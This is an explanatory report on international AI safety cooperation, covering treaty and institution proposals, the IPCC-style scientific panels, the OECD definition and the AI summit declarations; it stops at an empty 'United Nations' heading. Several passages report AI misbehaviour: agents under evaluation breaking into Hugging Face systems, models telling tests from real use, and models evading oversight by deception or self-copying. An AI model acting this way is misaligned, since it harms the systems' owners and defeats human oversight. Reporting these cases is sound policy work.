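# International standards and cooperative frameworks for AI safety: the proposals made after 2014 and how far they have been realised

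## What international cooperation on AI safety is for, and who first proposed it

International cooperation on AI safety is the work that governments, companies and researchers in different countries do together to keep advanced artificial intelligence (AI) from causing serious harm. It ranges from joint scientific reports and summit declarations to more ambitious arrangements, such as inspection treaties and laboratories owned jointly by several states. Most of the proposals date from after 2014. They are usually modelled on an existing international regime, meaning the rules, bodies and habits by which states manage a shared problem such as nuclear material, the climate or air travel.

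AI could cause several kinds of harm. Someone may use a model to design a toxic chemical or attack a power grid. A system in charge of something important may behave in ways its engineers did not foresee. The most serious worry is loss of control, in which humans can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

### Why national law may fall short

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argued that a government may not be able to protect its citizens by regulating only the AI companies on its own territory. People in one country use AI products that a company runs in another, and the effects of an accident or an attack can reach anywhere. A trained model is also easy to move, because it consists of weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who obtains the file and has enough hardware can run it under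 another country's laws. Training also gets cheaper. Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the computing cost of a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years, so many more firms become able to afford a capability that only a few have today.

Competition discourages governments from imposing costly precautions on their own firms, because they fear that firms elsewhere will overtake them. Opponents of regulation were already using that argument in 2023. Every government might still prefer that all of them take precautions, and an agreement can make them more willing to do so if each party can tell whether the others are keeping it.

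Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, gave a more ordinary reason for cooperation, which holds even for people who think catastrophe unlikely. Rules that countries write separately tend to conflict, and these conflicts burden firms and users who fall under several sets of rules. Lawmakers have limited ability and willingness to control their rules' effects abroad.

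Ho and colleagues thought an international governing body might be valuable if the dangers of AI are global in scope and if the technical defences a country can build alone are not enough. Powerful states can also influence AI in other countries without an agreement. Maas and Villalobos (2023), in the Institute for Law & AI's literature review *International AI Institutions*, pointed to export controls on AI chips and to the "Brussels effect", in which one large market's rules spill over into other countries. Neither requires other countries' consent, but neither restrains the powerful state itself.

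### Basic terms

A binding treaty creates legal duties for the states that ratify it. States or companies can endorse a non-binding agreement, such as a summit declaration, without taking on any legal duty. Lawyers also speak of hard and soft law, and many treat the difference as one of degree. Erdélyi and Goldsmith took three measures from Abbott and Snidal: how precise the rules are, how strongly they oblige, and whether the parties give a third party the power to interpret and enforce them. An instrument that is weak on any one of these is soft law, so even a ratified treaty can be soft law if its promises are vague and no court can enforce them.

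A technical standard is a specification published by a standards body. It is voluntary unless a law, contract or regulator requires it. Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement.

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, so which models count as frontier changes quickly. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, for example 10^26. Some rules apply only to models whose training compute exceeds a set amount, called a compute threshold. Compute appeals to people who design agreements because frontier training needs large data centres, which are easier to track than ideas or code.

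### The early proposals, 2013 to 2018

In 2013, slightly before the other treaty proposals, a scholar named Wilson suggested an "Emerging Technologies Treaty", which the Institute for Law & AI review describes. The treaty would require states to regulate or temporarily prohibit a line of research, including AI research, if a body of experts found reasonable grounds for concern about it.

The argument about races reached a wider public in July 2014, when the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. The title refers to AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Bostrom reasoned that if several projects are close to building it and the first to succeed will gain a great deal, each has a motive to skimp on precautions to improve its chance of winning. With Armstrong and Shulman, he also studied this race as a formal model. He argued that collaboration would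 relieve the pressure to skimp, slow progress enough for considered responses, let teams share ideas about safety, reduce the damage from conflict and spread the gains more fairly.

Bostrom thought that rivals would agree most easily while none of them knew who would come out ahead, but that few people would think the matter important at that stage. For the time being he proposed only a "common good principle", under which people should develop superintelligence solely for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals.

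*Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group guide to this part of the book, includes objections from Miles Brundage, who later worked at OpenAI and was one of Ho's co-authors. He thought the race model was probably too simple to fit reality. Customers might reward careful companies, and a system that works closely with people may need to be safe to be useful. A secretive international project also makes less sense if AI arrives through long, incremental work than if it arrives in a jump. The guide adds that a team that wins by neglecting safety may inherit a ruined world, so even a selfish team has some reason to take care, and racing may lead to too little safety rather than none. These objections make the race look milder, but they do not remove the gap between what each team would choose alone and what all of them would choose together.

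In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, released an open letter on AI research, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed it by 11 January, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from CSER, a Cambridge research centre. The total later passed 11,000 and included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Yann LeCun of Facebook and Geoffrey Hinton. The signatories asked for more research on making AI systems robust and beneficial, but did not mention international cooperation.

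The letter matters here because of the longer document behind it, in which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) asked how to judge an AI policy. They suggested considering whether compliance can be verified, whether the policy can be enforced, whether it reduces risk, whether it leaves room for desirable technology, whether it is likely to be adopted, and whether it can adapt. They also asked whether autonomous weapons could be defined precisely enough to ban, and whether a ban would hold in practice. Verification has remained difficult, and Ho and colleagues wrote in 2023 that negotiating it is always fraught, citing the Biological Weapons Convention as a case where it failed.

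An explicit call for cooperation came two years later, in January 2017, when the same institute held a conference at Asilomar, California, and the participants drew up 23 principles. The fifth of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) reads: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." Conn (2017), in *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?*, explained this principle as a response to competition in which whoever reaches a breakthrough first gains the money, prestige and market power. The last principle repeats Bostrom's almost word for word and adds that the benefit should go to humanity "rather than one state or organization". About 1,200 AI and robotics researchers signed the principles, which placed the duty to cooperate on development teams but created no body to oversee it and set no penalty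 for teams that cut corners.

Proposals for an organisation followed soon after. In December 2017, Chidambaram's *Towards an unanimous international regulatory body for responsible use of Artificial Intelligence* called for one regulator for all applications of AI. In 2018, Olivia Erdélyi, a legal scholar, and Judy Goldsmith, a computer scientist, proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Organization. It would bring together governments, industry and academics, serve as a forum and set standards.

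In the extended version of 2020, Erdélyi and Goldsmith worked out what legal form such a body should take. Some features of AI favour hard law, because violations are difficult to detect and states would have strong incentives to cheat. Others favour soft law, because nobody could foresee which problems would arise, states guard their control over military technology, and agreement among the major powers looked remote. They concluded that the organisation should start informally in a neutral country, issue recommendations and guidelines, and take on binding powers later if support grew. It should also start early, before governments had adopted diverging policies that would be politically difficult to undo. They acknowledged that soft law creates less pressure to comply and often never becomes binding. By 2020 they also accepted that an existing body might take on the role instead.

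The main calls and proposals after that came in this order:

- **2018 to 2019:** Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI. The United States blocked it at the G7, the group of large advanced economies, and negotiations moved to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).
- **March 2023:** The Future of Life Institute published a letter asking laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4.
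- **December 2023:** A United Nations advisory body of 39 experts released a preliminary report that took for granted several international AI institutions.
- **September 2025:** The same institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support.

### Seven models and four designs

By 2023 there were enough proposals to classify, and Maas and Villalobos, in the Institute for Law & AI review, grouped them by what each proposed body would do. They matched each group with existing organisations that do the same kind of work in other fields.

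| Model | What the body does | Existing example |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | Assesses the evidence without prescribing policy | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) |
| Political consensus-building and norm-setting | Helps states converge on a response | OECD |
| Coordination of policy and regulation | Aligns national rules and helps countries apply them | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) |
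| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | Stops the spread or reckless use of a dangerous technology | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) |
| Stabilisation and emergency response | Looks for systemic weaknesses, gives warning and coordinates responses | Financial Stability Board |
| International joint research | Pools money and scientists for a common project | CERN, the European particle physics laboratory |
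| Distribution of benefits and access | Brings a technology to those who lack it | Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance |

Maas and Villalobos counted 49 proposals for new AI institutions. About a third concern enforcement and about a quarter joint research, while only two concern emergency response. Writers on AI had thought much more about preventing a dangerous system than about what governments should do together once one is out of control. The count mostly leaves out plans to extend existing bodies, because Maas and Villalobos looked for proposals to create new ones. They warned that states increasingly prefer to extend the bodies they already have, and that analogies with organisations founded decades ago may understate how much world politics has changed.

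Nuclear history shaped much of this thinking. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from it and found that nuclear models appear dominant in proposals about global catastrophe and international security. The European Union's AI Act and the OECD's AI principles draw on other sources, including product-safety law and ideas of responsible innovation. This difference helps explain why existing rules look so little like the bodies proposed in the literature. Critics of the nuclear analogy object that AI is a general-purpose technology, hard to detect and largely in private hands. Hatz replied that the comparison can be useful even where it breaks down, because it can show why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

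Ho and colleagues developed four designs in more detail. One, a Commission on Frontier AI, would bring experts together to establish the state of scientific knowledge about AI's opportunities and risks, as the IPCC does for climate change. Ho and colleagues feared that the commission would have too little research to assess and that governments would politicise its work.

An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. Monitoring could be as light as self-reporting, which the Paris climate agreement uses, or as intrusive as inspecting large data centres. Members could encourage other states to take part by restricting imports of AI from countries without certification, much as states refuse flights from jurisdictions that lack ICAO certification. The main worry was that international standard-setting is too slow for a field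 in which a year-old frontier model is already outdated.

The other two designs would share AI resources. A Frontier AI Collaborative would acquire or build advanced systems and give access to countries that could not afford them, with Gavi as one precedent. It might spread dangerous capabilities along with useful ones, and access alone does little for a country without the infrastructure or training to use it. An AI Safety Project modelled on CERN would give leading researchers the computing power and models they need for safety work. But companies might refuse to hand over their most valuable models, and the project could draw safety researchers away from the laboratories where risky systems are developed. Ho and colleagues did not claim that these four designs were the best possible grouping, and none of them is mainly an emergency-response body.

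### One body or many

Nearly all these plans involve founding an institution, which raises the prior question of whether one central organisation or several overlapping ones should govern AI. Peter Cihon, who had argued for international AI standards in 2019, examined this question with two colleagues in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020). They used the history of other international regimes to make a strong case against a single body.

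Central bodies are slow to set up and slow to negotiate through. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree on tariff cuts of 26 percent. The trade round that began in 1986 took 91 months to reach cuts of 38 percent among 125 parties. Once established, a central body can be fragile, because lobbyists have a single target and a public failure may discredit later attempts. It also has to choose between broad membership and strict rules, because strict rules keep powerful states out. The negotiators of the Paris agreement, for example, weakened its obligations so that the United States could join.

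Several of their examples, however, support having a central body. Under the treaty that protects the ozone layer, governments encouraged a replacement chemical that turned out to be a potent greenhouse gas, and there was no central environmental authority to reconcile protecting the ozone layer with limiting warming. Having many separate forums also favours rich countries and large firms, which can afford to send people to all of them and can take an issue to whichever suits them. Cihon and colleagues therefore concluded that a well-designed central body with a manageable mandate would be beneficial, and that only a badly designed one that states could not easily replace might be "a fate worse than fragmentation".

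Defenders of central coordination can point out that the alternative is slow. Separate trade agreements took decades to grow together into the World Trade Organization, and AI may develop too fast for that. Erdélyi and Goldsmith wanted coordination from the outset for this reason. More recently, *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) reported agreement among participants in a policy dialogue that fragmentation creates problems unless someone deliberately maps and coordinates the pieces. Calling for a coordinator is a narrower demand than calling for a world AI agency, and it fits the brittleness argument better, because a coordinator can fail without causing the rest of the system to fail.

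Events have favoured many separate institutions over a single central one. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a US research institute, observed that many people now expected overlapping institutions for particular uses and effects of AI. *Fragmentation in AI governance is the new normal*, a commentary from the Council on Foreign Relations, treats 2025 as the year when people in the debate gave up on global coherence. It is still unclear which design would work better, because nobody has tried the central one.

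### Four degrees of realisation

Governments and organisations can give speeches about a proposal, sign it and even set up a secretariat for it without anyone changing what they do. This report uses four grades to distinguish these stages and illustrates them with older regimes.

- **Proposed only:** someone has published the idea and no government or company has adopted it. The Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have given an international authority a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work, never got further.
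- **Agreed on paper:** states or companies have endorsed a text, but the work it describes has not begun. The Kyoto Protocol on climate took eight years to enter into force after negotiators had finished it.
- **Operating:** a body or procedure is doing its job, as the IPCC does when it assesses climate science.
- **Operating with outside checks:** someone independent of the parties also verifies that they do what they promised. IAEA inspectors do this for nuclear material.

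The grades measure how far a proposal has been realised, not how much good it does. The two can differ because a body may run smoothly for years on a task that does little to reduce the danger.

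## Scientific panels that establish the facts

Expert panels are among the few institutions proposed for AI that now exist and publish, partly because a government gives up very little by agreeing to a scientific study. Most plans for such a panel start from the example of the IPCC, the climate panel that two United Nations (UN) agencies founded in 1988.

### How the climate panel works

The IPCC does no research of its own. Its 195 member governments meet in a plenary, which decides what reports to commission and sets the rules for writing them. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and a bureau of scientists elected by the governments picks from the nominees. The authors, who are unpaid, write a first draft for outside experts to review and a second for experts and governments to review together. The authors have to respond to every comment, and the volume on physical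 science in the latest full assessment drew about 78,000 comments.

At the end, government delegates and the authors go through the Summary for Policymakers line by line. Delegates must reach consensus, so one determined delegation can hold up a sentence for hours, though the authors can reject wording that contradicts the underlying chapters. The procedure is slow and sometimes makes the text less clear, but a government that has accepted a sentence will find it hard to dispute the science later. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, wrote in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that a cycle takes six to seven years and that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

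### The panel that France and Canada wanted

In December 2018, Canada and France announced a panel modelled on the IPCC. The United States blocked it, and the negotiators settled on a looser body, the Global Partnership on AI. The partnership began in June 2020 with 15 founding members, including the United States. The OECD hosted its secretariat, and two centres, in Montreal and Paris, supported its experts.

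The partnership's working groups ran projects on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work and innovation. They did not regularly assess the whole body of evidence, as the IPCC does. China never joined. In July 2024 the partnership merged with the OECD's AI programme, keeping its name and bringing together 44 countries. The panel of 2018 is therefore still graded "proposed only", because the partnership that replaced it took on a different task.

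### Two panels at work

At the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, governments revived the original idea by commissioning a report on the science of advanced AI. The British government chose Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it. The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* appeared in January 2025. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) narrowed the second edition to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Partly to avoid duplicating a new UN panel, they left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, all of which the first edition had covered.

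The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 by adopting the panel's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The panel's 40 members first met on 3 March 2026. They published a preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
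|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Climate science, impacts and responses | Emerging risks from the most capable general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military |
| Selection | Governments nominate authors and an elected bureau chooses | The chair leads over 30 writers; more than 30 countries and organisations nominate advisers | The Secretary-General picks 40 from over 2,600 applicants; the General Assembly appoints them for three years |
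| Final say on the text | Governments, for the summary | The chair and the writing team | The 40 members |
| Money and staff | Mostly voluntary government contributions | Staff from the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Montreal institute that Bengio founded | UN staff; donations from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund |
| Interval | Six to seven years | About a year | One year, with short briefs in between |

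Both AI panels follow the IPCC's main working method of synthesising others' research without recommending policies, and both recruited from many regions. Unlike the IPCC, they do not require governments to approve the text, so they avoid most of the delay that approval causes.

Countries disagreed over this choice at the UN. Oweke recalled that developing countries wanted governments to have some part in guiding the panel and a larger one in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a compromise in which an advisory council would review the annual report to give it political legitimacy. The General Assembly did not create such a council. It also did not write rules of procedure, so the panel has had to write its own.

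Governments may find it easier to ignore a panel they have not had to approve. The UN recorded 117 votes in favour of appointing the 40 members of its panel and two against, from Paraguay and the United States. According to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, the American delegate complained of the "nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen them and said the United States would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence. The list of governments that nominated advisers for the second *International AI Safety Report* includes China but not the United States. American scientists still worked on both reports, and two of them sit on the UN panel.

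### What they found

Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. At least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week. Twelve companies had published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable models, but most such efforts remained voluntary. Several companies had released models in 2025 with extra protections because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

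The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) covered many more topics, including jobs, schools, children's safety and the thousands of languages that AI serves badly. It covered weapons in less depth. The General Assembly had confined the panel to non-military matters, so it left out malicious uses of chemistry and biology where they touch the military domain. A government that wants an international assessment of AI and biological weapons has to use Bengio's other report.

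The UN panel's best-known figures show how concentrated computing power is. The United States hosted 75 percent of the capacity of the 500 largest known AI computing clusters in 2025, China 15 percent and the rest of the world 10 percent. US institutions produced 59 notable models that year, Chinese institutions 35 and institutions elsewhere 13. Private firms produced 91 percent of these models. Some steps in the supply chain depend on a single company with at least 80 percent of the world market, such as TSMC for the most advanced chips.

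The panel's figures count only known clusters, whatever they are used for, and sort them by location, not by who owns or controls them. The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel warns the window to govern* (2026) reads too much into them when it adds the first two shares together and describes the result as about 90 percent of the compute that trains the most capable systems. Still, the gap is so wide that better data would be unlikely to change the basic picture. This matters for international agreements because two governments have most of the relevant hardware on their territory, and one of them voted against the panel.

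The panel described this concentration and the problems it causes without recommending a remedy. Its mandate is to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", a formula the IPCC also uses. Its co-chairs, Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa, thought that recommendations would politicise the panel's evidence, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Others could still draw conclusions, and at the launch UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026).

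Despite this restraint, the panel drew political criticism. McNeil (2026) argued in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* that the UN's own plans would worsen the concentration its experts had warned about. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, saw even the panel's definition of AI as political because it mentions what systems do but not the people who develop and train them. The panel also does not always keep evidence separate from advice. For instance, it wrote that a proposed Global Fund on AI "may help" countries that cannot afford to develop the technology, which hints at a recommendation.

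### Does the evidence come too late?

Both panels acknowledge an "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, they may lock in measures that do not work, but if they wait for firm evidence, the harm may happen first. The objection to scientific panels is that they encourage governments to wait.

An AI panel that reported as rarely as the IPCC would be too slow to track capabilities. The UN panel cited a finding that the length of certain software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. If that continued, the tasks would become roughly three to eight times longer in the year between two annual reports, and more than a thousand times longer over a six-year IPCC cycle. The half-hour figure from February 2026 is already badly out of date.

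The panels have responded by publishing more often. Bengio's team issued two shorter updates, in October and November 2025, between the first and second editions of its report. The UN panel can release thematic briefs at any time, and it published the first on 21 September 2026. The brief covered an incident that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel concluded that three conditions for loss of control had come together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it.

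That is fast for a UN body, but, as Oweke noted, briefs undergo less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, and the panel issued this one as an "advance unedited version". Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) soon attacked its framing in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They thought the panel had treated an ordinary failure of security and oversight, for which the company should be liable, as a mystery about the model. They also objected to phrases that seemed to give the agents motives, such as the remark that agents "willingly took the risk" of losing a reward for the group's sake. The panel had in fact acknowledged that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked and had discussed liability, so the dispute is mostly about emphasis, which matters a good deal when a government is deciding whether to fund alignment research or change the law on damages.

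Publishing faster does not help when the evidence is missing. Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability may go unnoticed before release. The UN panel added that developers largely design the safety tests for their own models and that government experts mainly see the data developers choose to share. Climate scientists do not have this problem, because they can measure ocean temperature without a company's permission. A panel that only synthesises existing research can identify these gaps, but somebody else has to fill them by getting access to the models.

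Some of the findings stay current for longer. The shortage of reliable methods for controlling autonomous agents and the concentration of chips in two countries have persisted through several generations of models. An annual report is frequent enough for findings like these, so the objection is much weaker for them.

### Doubts about the UN panel's independence

A week after the preliminary report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) asked in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* how anyone could tell that the panel was independent of companies and states. Virginia Dignum had sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, so she was not hostile to it.

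They base their criticism on what the panel had not published. It named its four donors but gave no amounts or conditions, and it released no declarations of interest for individual members. It described the report as a broad consensus without showing where the 40 experts disagreed, although documenting disagreement is part of their job. It did not explain why frontier AI and catastrophic risk received so much attention. They also object that the panel relied on benchmark scores and forecasts from developers or people close to them, after warning against developers' assessments of themselves. The evidence for this last objection is mixed. The panel took its main chart of benchmark results from Epoch AI, a research group that does not build frontier models, but OpenAI had paid for the creation of one of the three tests shown.

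The UN panel is fairly well protected from state influence. The UN's *FAQ* on the panel says that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". Members have promised not to take instructions from any government, and the staff who help with drafting answer to the panel on matters of substance. In this respect the panel has more freedom than the IPCC, whose member governments can negotiate every line of the summary.

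The panel's safeguards against industry influence are weaker. The General Assembly requires members to disclose conflicts of interest when they are nominated and throughout their term, but it does not require anyone to publish the disclosures, so outsiders have to trust that someone reads and acts on them. Oweke counted four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. In September 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported close ties between the panel and donors who had financed AI companies the panel assesses.

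Tucker and colleagues stressed that they had no evidence of capture, and nothing in the preliminary report appears to favour the industry. They proposed modest remedies: a published method, records of how the panel deliberates, visible disagreements, a standing committee on conflicts of interest with rules for when members must step aside, and pooled funding with a firewall between the scientists and the UN office that supports them. The IPCC keeps members' disclosure forms confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. The UN panel could adopt the same arrangement without any action by the General Assembly.

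### Have the reports changed any decision?

Climate policy provides an example of what proof that a scientific panel influenced policy would look like. In October 2018 the IPCC published a special report on warming of 1.5°C. Within days the British government cited the report in asking its official climate advisers whether to tighten the national target. In May 2019 the advisers cited that request and recommended net-zero emissions by 2050. Parliament made the target law that June, in legislation that cited their advice.

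No comparable chain is on record for either AI report. The nearest thing to evidence comes from a July 2026 meeting of policy specialists, which Tanner and colleagues summarised without naming the speakers. Participants thought views on AI risks were converging across international forums, partly because of the two reports. Some thought the UN panel had helped move UN discussions beyond helping poorer countries build AI capacity and towards safety and security. Others thought the talks at the UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where the panel had presented its report, were abstract and lacked a clear path forward.

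These are the impressions of people who follow the subject closely, and they concern what governments talk about. A change in the agenda may come before a change in policy, as it did with climate change, where the IPCC's first report came two years before the first treaty. The UN panel's members started only in February 2026. The General Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel's mandate during a review in 2027, before the members' terms end in February 2029.

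## Declarations by governments: the OECD principles, the summits and the United Nations

A scientific panel leaves governments to decide what to do about its findings, and their most common joint action has been to sign a declaration. Signing is easy because a non-binding text rarely needs a vote in parliament and the next government can drop it without giving notice. Nobody inspects compliance, so the signatories may never learn whether the others kept their word.

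Declarations can still have effects. The officials who draft one have to agree on what its terms mean, and lawmakers may later borrow their definitions. If the text commits governments to meet again, each will want something to report at the next meeting. Ministers who already favour a law can cite the declaration when they argue for it at home. These effects depend on someone wanting to use the text, because a declaration cannot make an unwilling government or company act.

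### How the OECD's definition of AI became law

In May 2019 the 36 members of the OECD and six other countries adopted a Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence. Its five principles are that AI systems should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights and democratic values, be transparent, be robust and safe, and have someone accountable for them. The United States supported the text but opposed the expert panel that Canada and France wanted. A month later the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes China, India and Russia, welcomed AI principles that their ministers had drawn from the OECD's.

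The OECD principles are too general to settle disputes about particular systems. The OECD's definition of an AI system has had more influence, because every law on AI has to state what it applies to. The 2019 version covered machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". The US Congress copied it almost word for word into the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020.

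By 2023 the OECD's definition of an AI system was out of date. It did not mention content, which chatbots and image generators produce, and a model that learns from data may pursue objectives that no human defined. The OECD's members rewrote the definition in November 2023. Under the new definition, an AI system has "explicit or implicit objectives" and works out from its input what to produce, which can now be content as well as a prediction, recommendation or decision. The change matters for safety because, under the old wording, a developer could in principle have argued that a system acting on a goal nobody had given it fell outside a law that used the definition.

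Negotiators in Brussels were finishing the European Union's AI Act that autumn. The European Commission's 2021 draft had defined AI by reference to a list of programming techniques, but the final act of 2024 closely follows the new OECD wording. The Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention and California's 2025 law on frontier models also follow it closely. In Erdélyi and Goldsmith's terms, the OECD definition was precise but created no obligation until legislators wrote it into law.

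The EU and the United States share a definition but attach very different obligations to it. The EU bans some uses of AI and can fine companies, while the American act mostly coordinates federal research. The shared definition lets governments compare their rules and saves firms some legal work. The OECD's staff track what each country does with the principles and publish the results, but cannot penalise anyone.

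The OECD revised the principles in May 2024. Among other changes, it added that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. This addresses loss of control fairly directly, though the OECD qualified it with "as appropriate".

### Four summits

The OECD has a permanent staff to look after its principles. The AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in 2023 have no secretariat, and each host has set its own agenda.

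| Summit | Endorsed by | US | China | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU (leaders); 27 countries and the EU (ministers) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | Yes | No |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 91 countries and international organisations | Yes | Yes | Yes |

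*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern. Its promises were much milder than the warning. The governments at Bletchley Park resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks. Their agenda was to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop safety policies in each country, which could differ according to national circumstances. They encouraged developers to be open about their plans for handling dangerous capabilities but did not require it.

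The first part of the agenda went well. It led to the *International AI Safety Report*, and governments met again within seven months, as they had promised. The second part left each country free to do as it liked, so it is hard to say what would have broken it.

Ministers at the Seoul summit made the most specific promise of the series. They described two kinds of severe risk: a model might give meaningful help to non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, or it might "evade human oversight", for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe unless mitigated, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in France, according to their statement in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian government, 2024).

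The ministers' ambition to develop proposals for consideration fell short of a commitment to adopt thresholds, but the UK government, as host, announced in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* that nations had "signed up to developing proposals". China took part in the ministers' meeting but did not join the agreements, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2024). Brazil and Ireland, which had endorsed the Bletchley text, are also missing from the ministers' list. Leaders in Seoul backed cooperation among AI safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced models), and companies made their own safety commitments.

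Nine months later, the Paris statement contained no thresholds and did not mention the plan to propose them (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). In its one short paragraph on "Trust and Safety", the signatories commended the earlier summits and wrote, "we note the voluntary commitments launched there". They promised only to keep addressing risks to information integrity and to continue work on transparency. The statement did not mention biological weapons or the evasion of human oversight, which ministers had discussed at length in Seoul. The signatories gave more space to poorer countries' access to AI, jobs, energy use and a new platform for AI in the public interest.

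The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement, "apparently for contrary reasons", according to the Law Gazette. Vice President JD Vance told the summit "I am not here to talk about AI safety" and attacked burdensome regulation. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the London defence institute RUSI, reports widespread speculation that the American refusal was partly due to the statement's language on diversity and inclusion. A British spokesperson said the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not address the harder questions about national security. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it "difficult to pinpoint" what in the statement the British government disagreed with, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye,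 which had all endorsed the Bletchley text, are also missing from the Paris list.

A year later in New Delhi, the United States, Britain and China again all endorsed a single text, and this time Russia did too. The declaration had 88 endorsements by 21 February 2026 and reached 91 when Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). Only the first and last of the four summits produced a text that the American, British and Chinese governments all accepted, so those two texts are the fairest to compare.

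*AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India in Belgrade, 2026) never uses the word "safety" and uses "voluntary" ten times. The signatories praised the potential of "wide-scale adoption of AI". The Bletchley signatories had called it "especially urgent" to understand the dangers and act on them, but those in New Delhi noted that a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects remains important". They recognised the value of "industry-led voluntary measures" and of a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools and benchmarks for voluntary use. They "took note" of most of the other initiatives, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging them without endorsing them. The text contains little for signatories to carry out, so it would be hard for any of them to fail to comply. Switzerland will host the next summit in 2027.

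G20 ministers showed the same emphasis when they met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, in September 2026. In *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (G20, 2026), they asked governments to weigh "the opportunity cost of delayed or forgone adoption" when considering new rules. In a separate statement, they acknowledged the AI principles of 2019 but affirmed that "consumers will determine which AI models best meet their needs".

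The change of American government between Seoul and Paris partly explains this drift. The hosts also mattered, since France and India both wanted to attract investment and spread the use of AI. Leaders can apparently still agree on safety when the harm is familiar and the victims are easy to picture, as with protecting children. In June 2026, Tanner and colleagues report, the G7 leaders called for joint measures against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse and for designers to build safety into digital products for minors.

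### The United Nations

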